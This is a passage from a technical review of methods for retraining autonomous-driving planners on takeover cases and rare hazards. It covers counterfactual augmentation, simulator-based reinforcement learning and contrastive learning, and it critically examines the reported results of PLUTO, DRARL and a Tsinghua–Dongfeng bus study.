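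Training on badly chosen hazards may therefore be worse than training on none, although many of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. All the agents were also weak drivers, completing only about half of even the ordinary scenarios. The same generators might affect a competent planner differently.

### Changing as little as possible

In *Good Data Is All Imitation Learning Needs*, Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024) looked for counterfactuals, the smallest changes to a scene that would change the correct action, rather than dramatic near-collisions. Their planner is called CF-Driver.

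CARLA has a rule-based expert that knows the exact state of everything around the car. Samadi and colleagues first trained a simple classifier to predict the expert's action from the four nearest road users or traffic lights. Call the state of those four objects $o$, the classifier $\pi^T$ and a different action $a'$. The search then looks for an altered state $o'$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\bigl(\pi^T(o') - a'\bigr)^2 + \operatorname{dist}(o, o')$$

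The first term reaches zero when the classifier's action changes to $a'$, the second keeps the alteration small, and the weight $\lambda$ balances the two. The team then recreated the altered scene in CARLA and asked the expert for the correct trajectory. In one example, a green light was changed to red, and the expert's decision changed from driving on to stopping.

The two scenes in that example share a location, so the location cannot explain why the car should keep driving in one and stop in the other. A contrastive loss can also use such pairs by comparing the planner's internal representations of the two scenes.

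Samadi and colleagues fine-tuned an existing planner, InterFuser, on two datasets of similar size and tested it on long routes in a town that was not in the training data. With 264,246 ordinary samples, its driving score was 72.88 out of 100, barely above the original's 72.31. With 234,736 ordinary samples and 32,711 counterfactuals, it scored 84.23, close to the expert's 86.92. This is clearer evidence than the NeuroNCAP result that the counterfactuals mattered, because extra training on ordinary samples alone achieved little. Samadi and colleagues did not report variation between runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

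The method depends on an expert that can drive in any altered scene. A bus operator has no such expert for real roads. Human reviewers could say whether the bus should stop or go, but specifying an eight-second trajectory would be much harder.

### Rebuilding the episode around a takeover

Zhou and colleagues' method, DRARL, uses no target trajectories. It recreates the events before a takeover in a simulator, then trains the planner in that simulation. Their planner was trained by reinforcement learning from the start, so the results do not transfer directly to one trained by imitation.

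The method first looks for what went wrong:

1. For each road user in the recording, a prediction model samples 1,000 positions where it might be one second later. The model learned from the planner's own training history.
2. A smooth probability distribution fitted to these samples gives the probability of the position the road user actually reached. If it is below 0.01%, the behaviour counts as out of distribution, meaning that the planner has rarely or never met it.
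3. The method traces each road user back from the takeover and marks its first out-of-distribution moment as the start of the "reason" for the takeover.
4. If no road user has such a moment, the method discards the case as a casual takeover.

It then starts a simulation from the moment the responsible road user appears, and randomly chooses between two kinds of episode. In one, that road user repeats its recorded movements until just before the unusual behaviour, when a reactive traffic model takes over, so the unusual behaviour probably does not happen. In the other, the traffic model takes over only after the unusual behaviour has occurred as recorded. The planner therefore encounters the same cyclist sometimes rushing across and sometimes not, much as in the top row of the junction table. It is rewarded for speed and progress and penalised for collisions.

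Zhou and colleagues analysed 2,843 takeovers but retrained the planner on only two types of case: a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road, and an overtaking vehicle cutting in sharply. They rebuilt 100 cases of each type in CARLA, trained on at most about five of each, and tested on all 200.

| Training | Crossing: collided | Crossing: stuck | Crossing: passed | Cut-in: collided | Cut-in: stuck | Cut-in: passed |
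|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay of the recording | 45% | 0% | 55% | 42% | 0% | 58% |
| Reason placed at a random moment | 12% | 39% | 49% | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| DRARL | 0% | 18% | 82% | 6% | 13% | 81% |

(The "stuck" figures for plain replay and DRARL are what remains after collisions and passes.)

The replay result shows that rewards alone do not prevent narrow learning. When a cyclist follows the same recorded path whatever the car does, the planner can learn a response timed to that recording. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low pass rate to this kind of overfitting. This is plausible, but they do not separately report how the replay-trained planner did on the cases it was trained on.

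Placing the start of the reason for a takeover at the takeover itself hardly improved the planner, but earlier starts were not always better. Choosing the moment at random reduced collisions, but the car often got stuck. With DRARL, the car still got stuck in 18% of crossing cases and 13% of cut-ins, so the paper's claim that DRARL prevents excessive caution is only partly true.

The filter for casual takeovers needs a harder test. It correctly found no reason for a takeover in 92.5% of 2,400 frames, or 99.7% when it considered only road users within 20 metres, but those frames came from normal driving and were used as a substitute for casual takeovers. The filter also discards any failure in which all other road users behave normally, so it would discard the missed right turn in Ren and colleagues' fleet. DRARL is therefore suited to surprises caused by other road users, not to takeovers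 in general.

### Rewards instead of human examples

If a reward can teach a planner to handle failures, it might also replace imitation in the original training. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, made an early large-scale case for combining the two. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and maximised

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Bigl[\,\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R_t\Bigr]}_{\text{reward}} \;+\; \lambda\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{human}}}\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\bigr]}_{\text{imitation}}$$

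The first term sums the rewards $R_t$ the planner receives at each step in simulation, discounted by $\gamma$ so that later rewards count less. The second, an imitation term, grows as the planner assigns a higher probability to the human's actions. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. In situations unlike any in the recordings, the planner has to rely mainly on the reward.

The reward is zero when the car is at least a metre from other vehicles and falls as the gap narrows below that. A similar penalty applies near the edge of the road. Unlike the imitation loss, the reward penalises passing a parked van too closely more than passing it too widely.

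The table shows the percentage of ten-second test segments in which the planner had a collision or left the road. A separate model had ranked the segments by difficulty, and all four planners trained on the hardest 10%. Progress is the distance travelled along the route compared with the human's.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Progress, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|
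| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Rewards alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and rewards | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

Combining imitation with rewards helped mainly in rare cases. On the hardest segments, it had 38% fewer failures than the better imitation method and 40% fewer than rewards alone. Over all segments, it failed about as often as closed-loop imitation and made less progress.

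Lu and colleagues also trained a cloned planner on only the hardest 1% of segments. It failed on 7.66% of the hardest test segments, a higher rate than the planner trained on the hardest 10%. On all segments it failed 6.85% of the time, against 4.35% for a cloned planner trained on everything. Training on difficult cases alone made ordinary driving worse even though the hardest 1% contained 40,000 segments, far more than most collections of takeovers.

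*RAD* (2025) uses reinforcement learning in photorealistic reconstructions of real scenes but keeps an imitation term. *ZTRS* (2025) removes imitation from the training of a camera-based planner. *DriveZero* (2026), from a team at the carmaker Xiaomi EV, also uses no human trajectories as training targets. Its "teacher" planner, which is given the exact positions of surrounding road users, starts from random weights and is trained in simulated worlds built from 922,703 nuPlan scenes. A second planner, which receives only camera images, then learns to copy the teacher's trajectories.

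On a set of hard nuPlan scenarios with non-reactive traffic, the teacher scored 89.97, compared with 85.96 for a replay of the human drivers. Among the compared planners that used human demonstrations, the best scored 77.45. The camera-based planner matched the human score of 94.8 on NAVSIM and reached 95.3 with extra simulated scenes.

A teacher like this can also supply the correct action in altered scenes. The team gave it different destinations in the same recorded scene and trained the camera-based planner on the resulting trajectories, so one recording could provide several training examples. In the team's comparison, this worked better than training on human trajectories.

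The human drivers still had some influence, because the teacher's training goals were positions the drivers later reached. The benchmark scores also need some caution, because a planner trained for what a benchmark measures should do well on it, whether or not it drives better in other respects. The teacher's reward covers much the same qualities as the nuPlan score, and the camera-based planner learned to rank its candidates by the components of the NAVSIM score.

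### Simulated traffic and real roads

The quality of the simulator limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. In Lu and colleagues' simulator, other vehicles replay their recorded motion, so a planner that slows down may be hit from behind by a car that cannot react. Of the 40 failures they examined from their combined planner, 15 were collisions of this sort, compared with 6 of 40 for closed-loop imitation. Training on such episodes could discourage a planner from slowing down when it should.

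The reactive traffic in both *DriveZero*'s main results and nuPlan's reactive test follows a simple car-following rule. *DriveZero* acknowledges that real drivers respond differently and, for use on the road, trains a version in which copies of the planner also control some of the surrounding vehicles. That version gained little on nuPlan, which is unsurprising because the benchmark doesn't reward more natural interaction.

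Camera-based planners can also fail to detect inserted vehicles. In the *CriticalScenes* test scenarios, SparseDrive detected 99.5% of the inserted vehicles within 15 metres but only 71.8% of those 25 to 35 metres away. Some of that decline would occur with real vehicles too, because distant vehicles are small in the image. But when the planner cannot detect the threat and the training target is a swerve, it is trained to swerve without a visible cause, as it is with a real takeover record that is missing a vehicle.

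### Many variations, few sites

Augmentation can produce any number of cases without adding much new information. Suppose a bus operator makes 100 versions of each of its 756 failures from 20 junctions. If the correlation between cases from the same junction stays at 0.5, the 75,600 cases have an effective sample size of just under 40, about the same as for the original 756.

Varying the traffic can reduce that correlation. If the pedestrian appears from different directions, at different speeds and sometimes not at all, the correlation in pedestrian behaviour might fall to 0.1, which would raise the limit to 200. But the training data would still contain only 20 road layouts.

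The choice of starting scene therefore matters as much as the number of variations. Theocharous and colleagues contrast *CriticalScenes* with *World Engine* (2026), which reconstructs failure-prone events from driving logs and varies them. Starting from recorded failures keeps the hazards realistic but limits them to the places where they happened. *CriticalScenes* starts from ordinary drives, so it can add a threat wherever a vehicle has recorded a suitable scene, but the threats are invented. A bus operator could combine the two by taking the hazard from a real failure and inserting it into ordinary recordings of other junctions.

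None of these experiments tested that combination. Zhou and colleagues worked with real takeovers, but their test cases used the simulated map the planner was originally trained on. Their results show that a planner can learn from a few failures to handle others of the same type, but not whether it could do so at a junction it had never seen.

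## Contrastive learning on altered scenes

Augmentation needs a correct action for every altered scene, and often there is no reliable way to get one. If an engineer deletes the pedestrian from a recorded stop at junction J, the human driver's braking becomes wrong, but the recording contains no better trajectory to replace it. Contrastive learning can still use the altered scene, because it trains the planner to represent J differently with and without the pedestrian, which doesn't require knowing the correct action.

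### Anchor, positive and negative

The loss compares three versions of a scene. The anchor is the recorded scene. The positive is a copy altered so that the human's action is still right, such as J without a parked car across the street. The negative is a copy altered so that the action is wrong, such as J without the pedestrian.

All three pass through the planner's encoder, the part of the network that turns a scene into an internal list of numbers. A small extra network, the projection head, maps each list to a vector: $z$ for the anchor, $z^+$ for the positive and $z^-$ for the negative. The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them,

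$$\operatorname{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With $s^+ = \operatorname{sim}(z,z^+)$ and $s^- = \operatorname{sim}(z,z^-)$, the contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = -\log\frac{\exp(s^+/t)}{\exp(s^+/t)+\exp(s^-/t)}$$

where $t$ is a constant called the temperature. The fraction works like the probability of choosing the positive over the negative as the anchor's match, and the loss shrinks as that probability approaches 1. Dividing the top and bottom by $\exp(s^+/t)$ gives a simpler form, $\log\bigl(1+\exp(-(s^+-s^-)/t)\bigr)$, so the loss depends only on the gap between the two similarities.

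Suppose the anchor's similarity is 0.9 to the positive and 0.7 to the negative. At a temperature of 0.1 the loss is $\log(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.13. At a temperature of 1 it is $\log(1+e^{-0.2})$, or about 0.60. The smaller loss does not mean a weaker push on the network. Training responds to the slope of the loss, which is steeper here at the lower temperature:

| Gap $s^+ - s^-$ | Loss at $t=0.1$ | Slope at $t=0.1$ | Loss at $t=1$ | Slope at $t=1$ |
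|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (negative looks more similar) | 2.13 | 8.81 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 5.00 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 1.19 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

At a low temperature, the contrastive loss mainly pushes apart scenes that the encoder still confuses and has little effect on those it already separates. At a temperature of 1, it pushes both kinds apart with nearly equal strength.

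The table also shows why altered copies make better negatives than scenes picked at random. A random scene from another street differs from the anchor in layout, traffic and speed, so the encoder can separate the two by almost any feature, and the gap is large from the start. The copy of J without the pedestrian has the same kerbs, buildings and approach speed as the anchor, so the encoder can separate the two only by representing the pedestrian.

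The loss can handle several negatives per anchor by adding a term for each to the denominator. *Discrete Contrastive Learning for Diffusion Policies in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a study of planners that learn different driving styles, compared such a loss with one that uses a single negative. Planners trained with many negatives crashed in 4.0% of runs, and those trained with one crashed in 4.8%. Each figure averages five training runs and has a margin of about 0.7 to 0.8 points (two standard errors), so the difference could be due to chance.

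### PLUTO and its six alterations

The bus study builds on PLUTO, an imitation-trained planner for nuPlan. Cheng, Chen and Chen (2024), in *PLUTO*, wanted to correct planners that pick up the wrong cause from recordings, for example by slowing down because nearby cars do and not because the light is red. Trial and error in simulation would expose such mistakes, but it complicates training. They expected contrast to give some of the same benefit more cheaply, and defined six ways to alter a scene:

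| Alteration | Role |
|---|---|
| Slightly change the car's own position, speed, acceleration and steering | Positive |
| Remove road users that do not interact with the car | Positive |
| Remove everything ahead of the car | Negative |
| Insert a vehicle on the car's path, so that the recorded trajectory would, for example, hit it | Negative |
| Remove road users that interact with the car | Negative |
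| Reverse the traffic light when the car approaches it with no vehicle in front | Negative |

The program gives each inserted vehicle the motion of a random vehicle elsewhere in the training batch, which keeps the motion realistic. For every training scene, it picks one positive and one negative alteration at random. The recorded scene and the positive version keep the human's trajectory as their imitation target, while the negative version is used only in the contrastive loss. Processing three versions of each scene roughly doubled the training time, from 22 hours to 45.

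Cheng and colleagues added the planner's components one at a time and tested each stage on 280 nuPlan scenarios. The table compares the stage that added contrastive training with the one before it. Higher values are better throughout.

| Measure | Without contrastive training | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 90.69 | 91.66 |
| Collisions | 97.57 | 97.59 |
| Time to collision | 94.74 | 94.38 |
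| Progress | 89.86 | 91.30 |
| Comfort | 94.33 | 96.39 |
| Speed limit | 97.13 | 96.58 |

The planner drove further and more smoothly, but it avoided collisions no better, although two of the four negative alterations concern the vehicle in front. The overall gain of 0.97 points is also small in absolute terms, equivalent to fewer than three of the 280 scenarios going from zero to full marks, and there are no repeated training runs to show how much the score varies by chance. However, the planner was already close to the 94.24 that a replay of the human drivers scored on the same scenarios, and the new stage closed about a quarter of that gap.

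The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the contrastive loss either, because that stage introduced the loss together with the altered scenes, and the positives also serve as extra imitation data. A version with the same positives but no contrastive loss would have separated the two effects.

Other components raised PLUTO's score more. Randomly hiding the car's own motion during training added 2.60 points, and a rule-based check on the planner's candidates added 1.91. With all components included, PLUTO scored 93.21 on the larger nuPlan test with non-reactive traffic, ahead of the rule-based PDM-Closed at 93.08. With reactive traffic, PDM-Closed led 93.20 to 92.06.

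PLUTO has since done well on interPlan, the benchmark that adds hazards to nuPlan scenes. In the comparison in *Plan-R1* (2025), it scored 57.74 without its rule-based check, ahead of Plan-R1 itself (56.64), Diffusion Planner (50.07) and PlanTF (47.72). *Plan-R1* attributes this to the benchmark, which adds and removes road users much as PLUTO's training does. That would mean PLUTO had trained on similar changes and the others had not. Its ten-point lead over PlanTF can't be attributed to contrastive learning alone, since the two planners also differ in architecture and in their other losses. InterPlan scores also aren't comparable between papers. The FlowDrive study gave Diffusion Planner 24.71 before reweighting, about half the figure in *Plan-R1*, so the two teams must have set up the planner or the test differently.

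### Contrast between cities

A contrastive loss can also make a planner more sensitive to where it is driving. In *Learning to Drive Anywhere*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2023) wanted one camera-based planner to adapt to local rules and customs in 11 cities. For example, people drive on the left in Singapore, New York bans right turns on red, and drivers in Pittsburgh often let an oncoming car turn left in front of them when the light turns green.

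Their planner receives the name of the city as an input. Three parallel parts of the network, called heads, each adjust the image features in a different way, and a vector $\alpha$ sets how much each head counts. The region loss acts on that vector:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{region}} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\log\frac{\sum_{p\in P(i)}\exp\bigl(d(\alpha_i,\alpha_p)/t\bigr)}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}\exp\bigl(d(\alpha_i,\alpha_a)/t\bigr)}$$

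Here $B$ is the training batch, $P(i)$ is the set of positives, which are samples from the same city as sample $i$, and $A(i)$ contains those samples plus the negatives, which are samples from other cities. All the samples are unaltered scenes. The similarity $d$ is the negative distance between two vectors. Training makes the planner use its heads similarly within a city and differently across cities.

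Adding this loss reduced the ADE over two and a half seconds from 1.09 to 1.06 metres. Another contrastive loss, which compares the planner's own trajectories for different navigation commands, reduced it to 1.07, and both together reduced it to 1.05. These gains are small compared with those from the architecture, which had already reduced the error from 1.32. A version trained by federated learning, where each city's data stays with its owner, could not use the region loss but still reached 0.98.

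The full planner also beat an older one in the CARLA simulator, with a driving score of 0.50 against 0.36, but Zhu and colleagues did not measure how much the contrastive losses contributed. When they contrasted commands using unrelated scenes in the batch as negatives, the planner drove worse, probably because those scenes differed in much more than the command.

Sensitivity to place makes sense for traffic rules, which differ between cities, but it would do harm at the level of single junctions. If all scenes from junction J were treated as positive pairs, the encoder would learn to represent them alike whether or not a pedestrian was there. That representation would support the memorised rule "brake at J". Contrastive learning can therefore counter memorisation or encourage it, depending on how the engineer picks the pairs.

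### From takeover to training case

In the bus study, Yang and colleagues from Tsinghua University and the vehicle maker Dongfeng applied PLUTO's approach to real failures. Their method, disengagement-triggered contrastive continual learning (DTCCL), uses PLUTO as the starting planner.

The logging system marks each frame as automated or manual. It records a takeover when 30 consecutive automated frames are followed immediately by 20 consecutive manual ones. This rule excludes brief touches of the controls and takeovers that come just after the automation is switched on.

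The paper is unclear about when the takeover happens. It places the takeover at the last of the 20 manual frames and describes the 50-frame segment as centred there, but a segment of 30 automated frames followed by 20 manual ones ends at that frame. This matters because the alterations use the frames before the takeover, which is meant to exclude the human's emergency manoeuvres. If the takeover is the last manual frame, that window can include 19 frames of human driving, or nearly two seconds at ten frames a second.

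To remove casual takeovers, Yang and colleagues rebuilt every recorded event in a simulator, had the pre-trained planner drive it again, and kept only the 756 events in which the planner consistently failed. This filter is sensible and needs no human reviewers, but it can also discard genuine failures. A bus that hesitated because of a cyclist's particular movement may do fine if the simulated cyclist moves a little differently.

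### What the bus study alters

The positives are similar to PLUTO's. One kind shifts the bus slightly in position, heading or speed. A safety checker then tests whether the bus can continue without colliding, leaving the road or exceeding limits on acceleration, jerk and turning rate. If it can't, the program tries a smaller shift. The other kind removes road users that have little influence on the bus, but always keeps the vehicle in front and any vehicle with priority.

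There are four kinds of negative:

- inserting a slow or braking vehicle in front of the bus
- removing the vehicle in front
- removing road users that interact strongly with the bus
- shifting the bus so far that it collides or breaks a rule

In all the negatives, the human's recorded action no longer suits the altered scene. Yang and colleagues describe the contrast as one between safe and unsafe behaviour, but that only partly fits. Removing the vehicle in front produces a negative just as inserting one does, even though it makes the scene safer. The anchor is hardly safe either, as it comes from the moments before a failure. The encoder therefore learns to detect changes that matter for the decision, which is useful, but it does not learn to rank scenes by how dangerous they are.

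Removing road users is risky because the program may misclassify a relevant one as irrelevant. The bus study checks whether a road user's predicted position overlaps the path of the bus within a set time. At J, the human stopped two metres short of the pedestrian, so if the check uses the path the human drove, the pedestrian never overlaps it and counts as irrelevant. The program could then delete the pedestrian, label the altered scene a positive and keep the stop as its target, which would teach the planner to brake at an empty J. Checking against the path the planner had intended would avoid this, but the paper doesn't specify which path it uses.

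A study of crowds found two more ways in which removal can go wrong. Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, worked on predicting where pedestrians will walk. In a simulator, they could remove one person, run the same scene again and measure the effect exactly:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \lVert y_\varnothing - y_i \rVert$$

where $y_\varnothing$ is the path of the person of interest in the full scene, $y_i$ is that person's path without neighbour $i$, and the bars denote the average distance between the two. Some neighbours had a large effect without ever being directly visible to the person of interest, because they changed the path of someone in between. An overlap check misses such indirect influences. Effects also added up. Removing any one of several unimportant neighbours changed almost nothing, but removing more than two together often changed the path. A method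 that deletes unimportant road users at random, several at a time, will therefore sometimes produce a positive with the wrong target.

### The three-part loss

Retraining minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_1\,\mathcal{L}_{BC}^{\text{dis}} + w_2\,\mathcal{L}_{CL} + w_3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{stab}}$$

The training loss has three terms. The first is the behaviour cloning loss on the takeover cases and their positives, with the human's corrective driving as the target. The second is the contrastive loss, and the third is a stability penalty that keeps the new planner close to the old one.

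Yang and colleagues leave the negatives out of the imitation term. If the human drove on for 40 metres and the program inserts a stopped van 15 metres ahead, imitating the recorded trajectory would train the planner to drive into the van. The correct trajectory might be a stop or a lane change, but they have no way to compute it. Samadi and colleagues could get actions for their altered scenes from CARLA's rule-based expert, so their planner learned a new action from each one. The bus planner learns from a negative only that the scene is different.

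The paper is less clear about how much ordinary driving data retraining uses. Its definition of the augmented dataset includes the original driving data, but the imitation term covers only the human's corrective actions. If retraining left out the original data, the stability penalty was the only guard against forgetting.

The retrained planner must pass a check on both ordinary and takeover scenes before the operator installs it on the buses. The cycle then repeats with new takeovers.

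### Results on past takeovers

Yang and colleagues tested four planners on more than 2,500 past takeovers in their own closed-loop simulator. The four were the pre-trained planner, one simply retrained on the takeover cases, one trained with the positives as extra imitation data but no contrastive loss, and the full method. The measures follow nuPlan, and higher is better for all of them.

| Planner | Overall | Collisions | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | Comfort | Speed limit |
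|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 44.56 | 94.61 | 98.64 | 42.87 | 41.08 | 61.28 | 99.99 |
| Plain retraining | 51.53 | 94.49 | 99.16 | 60.04 | 44.50 | 60.88 | 99.39 |
| Retraining with positives | 51.23 | 94.05 | 92.22 | 60.72 | 37.74 | 61.00 | 98.99 |
| Full method | 69.66 | 96.48 | 99.02 | 85.67 | 75.42 | 58.70 | 100.00 |

With nuPlan's weights, the full method's weighted average is 17.5 points higher than plain retraining's. Progress accounts for 9.7 of these points and time to collision for 8.0, while the small changes in speed and comfort almost cancel out.

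A planner can keep larger gaps simply by driving more slowly, but it then makes less progress. The full method kept larger gaps and still covered about three quarters of the distance the human did, up from less than half. The paper attributes the method's slightly lower comfort to more conservative driving, which is hard to reconcile with the increase in progress.

Collisions changed much less. Plain retraining did not reduce them at all, even though it raised the time-to-collision score by 17 points. If every at-fault collision scored zero, the planner collided in about 138 of 2,500 scenarios with plain retraining and about 88 with the full method. That would be a worthwhile reduction, but takeovers on fixed routes cluster at the same places, so the 2,500 scenarios provide less evidence than 2,500 independent ones would.

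Adding positives without contrast may have done harm. The drivable-area score fell from 99.16 to 92.22, so the bus left the road in about 195 of 2,500 scenarios instead of about 21. The paper does not discuss this drop. The full method used the same kinds of positives and stayed on the road, so the positives alone can't explain it. Perhaps the contrastive loss or the stability penalty prevented the harm, or perhaps that one training run went badly.

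### Claims that do not match the table

The abstract gives a 48.6% improvement over direct retraining, while the results section gives the same figure as the improvement over the pre-trained planner. Neither matches the published scores. The increase from 51.53 to 69.66 is about 35%, and the increase from 44.56 to 69.66 is about 56%. A 48.6% increase would need a starting score of 46.9, which none of the planners has. The figure may be left over from an earlier set of results.

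The text also describes retraining with positives as second best and cites this as support for augmentation, but in the table it comes third, behind plain retraining. The two overall scores are only 0.3 points apart, too close to rank the methods with any confidence, but they don't support the claim that the positives helped by themselves.

The paper's two examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because both compare only the pre-trained planner with the full method. Plain retraining may have fixed them too. In one, the planner failed to stop at a red light that the perception system had detected, but stopped after retraining. In the other, the guardrail case, it learned to overtake without swinging out so far. Contrastive learning is an especially doubtful explanation for the red-light case, because the bus study's list of negatives leaves out PLUTO's reversed traffic light. The more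 obvious explanation is that the planner learned to copy the human's stop through the imitation loss.

### What might explain the gain

An 18-point lead over plain retraining is large, and these discrepancies do not erase it, but its cause is less clear. Yang and colleagues credit the contrastive loss with structuring the planner's representations around safety, but they did not test that loss alone, and they report one score per method with no repeated runs. The descriptions of the two simpler retraining methods also do not mention a stability penalty. If only the full method had one, the penalty may explain some of the lead.

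Plain retraining may also have been at a disadvantage, because PLUTO's published recipe already includes a contrastive loss. If the bus planner was pre-trained with that recipe, the full method continued the same kind of training, while the simpler methods dropped a loss that the earlier training had relied on. Dropping the loss could harm the planner even if adding it to a planner trained without it would help little.

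The planner was trained on nuPlan's cars and may also have needed to adapt to a bus. It covered only 41% of the human's distance in the test, which suggests a general mismatch with the vehicle, the roads or the simulator on top of any trouble with rare hazards. Retraining on almost any data from the routes might have corrected some of that mismatch. A control retrained on ordinary stretches of the same routes would show how much of it such data corrects.

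Memorisation may explain part of the gain if the test cases include the 756 training cases, which the paper does not specify. If all of them were included, they would make up about 30% of the test. For them alone to account for the full method's 25-point gain over the pre-trained planner, their scores would have to rise by 83 points on average. That is barely possible on a 100-point scale, so some of the gain almost certainly came from other takeovers. For them alone to account for the 18-point lead over plain retraining, they would have to score 60 points higher on average under the full method than under plain retraining, which is unlikely but possible.

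The planner may have improved on other takeovers by learning the locations, because those takeovers happened on the same routes. The paper doesn't test the planner at junctions kept entirely out of training. It also doesn't score ordinary driving, which makes the rule "brake at junction J" harder to detect. In a test made up of takeovers, a planner that always stops at J gets full credit whenever the human stopped there too.

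The paper also does not give takeover rates on the road before and after an update, so its conclusion that the method reduces overfitting is inferred from higher average scores in simulation.

### Whether contrast can break the link to a place

The junction example shows how far the method could help in principle. With the stops at J as the training cases, the planner would see these scenes:

| Scene | Role | Action to imitate |
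|---|---|---|
| J, pedestrian steps out | Anchor | Stop |
| J, pedestrian steps out, parked car removed | Positive | Stop |
| J, pedestrian removed | Negative | None |
| K, pedestrian steps out | Not in the data | None |

In every scene with an action to imitate, that action is stopping at J, so a planner that always brakes at J has an imitation loss of zero. Its contrastive loss can also be as low as any other planner's. The contrastive loss requires the encoder to distinguish J with the pedestrian from J without, but the rest of the network can ignore the difference and brake in both cases.

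Contrastive training may still help, because the pre-trained planner can already drive through clear junctions. If training moves the representation of an empty J away from the emergency stops, it may end up nearer to those clear junctions, and the planner may drive through as it did before. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because the loss only requires the negative to be less similar to the anchor than the positive is, wherever the negative ends up. The loss also acts on the output of the projection head, while PLUTO's trajectory decoder uses the encoder's output before that head. The head can amplify a slight difference between two scenes, which would satisfy the loss without changing the driving much.

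Contrastive learning is even less likely to help at junction K. All three versions of each scene share junction J's layout, so the contrastive loss doesn't reward the planner for recognising the same hazard at a different junction.

Different pairs would address both problems, and a bus operator could get some of them from its own logs. An uneventful pass through J can serve as the negative for the stop at J, and it provides a valid human trajectory to imitate. The positive could be a similar hazard at another junction, either recorded or inserted, which would reward the planner for representing the pedestrian the same way at J and K. The experiments on PLUTO and the buses used neither kind of example.

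The closest evidence on performance in new places comes from the crowd simulations. Rahimi and colleagues trained their prediction model on people crossing an open area and tested it on a narrow street and on denser crowds. A contrastive loss that separated important neighbours from unimportant ones made the model better at identifying which neighbours mattered. But that loss, like the one in the bus study, pushes the representation equally far from the original scene when any important neighbour is removed, whether that neighbour had caused a slight swerve or a full stop. Rahimi and colleagues therefore also tried a loss that ranks the removals, so that a larger effect $\mathcal{E}_i$ has to produce a larger change in the representation. This finer information was particularly important in the unfamiliar settings. They measured each effect by rerunning the scene without that person, which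 a bus operator could do only in a simulator whose traffic reacts realistically.

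## Using unsafe trajectories as negative examples

The bus study kept the human's trajectory and altered the scene until the two no longer matched. Another group of methods keeps the recorded scene and trains the planner not to produce a trajectory that would be unsafe in it. At junction J, the pedestrian stays in the scene, and the negative example is a trajectory that drives through the junction.

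Unsafe trajectories provide information about danger that the imitation loss lacks. They are also easier to obtain than good trajectories, because a program can detect a collision from geometry alone, and nobody has to work out what the car should have done instead.

### Learning from the planner's own mistakes

Arasteh, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Learning on Failures*, used a planner that assigns a probability to each trajectory in a set of candidates. Imitation training raises the probability of the candidate closest to the human's path. That is impossible in situations the planner has reached through its own mistakes, because no human drove there. DAgger would ask an expert for the right action, but Arasteh and colleagues used an automatic check:

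1. Train the planner by imitation on recorded drives in the CARLA simulator, then cut the recordings into overlapping 12-second scenarios.
2. Let the planner drive in a sample of these scenarios while other road users repeat their recorded movements.
3. When it fails, save all the situations from that scenario.
4. In each saved situation, compare every candidate with the recorded future. A candidate is invalid if it collides, leaves the road, breaks a safety or traffic rule, is too uncomfortable or leaves the car stuck.
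5. Fine-tune on these situations, mixed with the original expert data, and collect new failures with the updated planner.

The loss on the saved situations is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{valid}} = -\log \sum_{\tau \in C_{\text{valid}}} P(\tau)$$

where $P(\tau)$ is the planner's probability for trajectory $\tau$ and $C_{\text{valid}}$ is the set of valid candidates. Suppose the planner gives 70% to a trajectory that hits the pedestrian, and 20% and 10% to two safe ones. The loss is $-\log 0.3$, or about 1.20. Moving the 70% to either safe trajectory, or sharing it between them, brings the loss to zero. The loss has no preference among valid trajectories, so the planner still depends on the expert data to learn which of them is good driving.

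The table gives results on Bench2Drive's 220 scenarios for planners with perfect information about the scene. The version with rewards adapts the method of Lu and colleagues.

| Training | Driving score | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 59.96 | 48.69% |
| Validity loss on the expert's situations | 60.01 | 49.23% |
| Imitation and rewards | 74.57 | 60.41% |
| Validity loss on the planner's failures | 77.30 | 72.25% |
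| The rule-based expert | 82.37 | 84.29% |

The validity loss had almost no benefit in situations that the expert had reached, so the improvement depended on collecting the planner's own failures. In a separate test with replayed traffic, the share of scenarios with a collision fell from 29.1% to 15.7%. The imitation loss rose sharply when validity training began and stayed above its earlier level, even as driving improved.

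Arasteh and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the check. It assumes that other road users do not react to the car, and it covers only the next three seconds, so a trajectory can pass and still leave the car stuck against a construction site.

### Mining failures close to the human path

Many recent planners use flow matching, which turns random noise into a trajectory over several steps, so they have no list of candidates whose probabilities training could lower. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents NegWAM, a method for a planner of this kind that also predicts future camera images.

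The planner's own output was a poor source of negatives. Eight trajectories that it generated for the same scene differed by an average of only 2 cm. Zhang and colleagues therefore searched a fixed set of about 16,000 trajectories, each four seconds long:

1. For each training scene, keep the trajectories with an ADE of less than 1 m from the human's.
2. Run each one through the NAVSIM scorer, with the surrounding traffic replayed from the recording.
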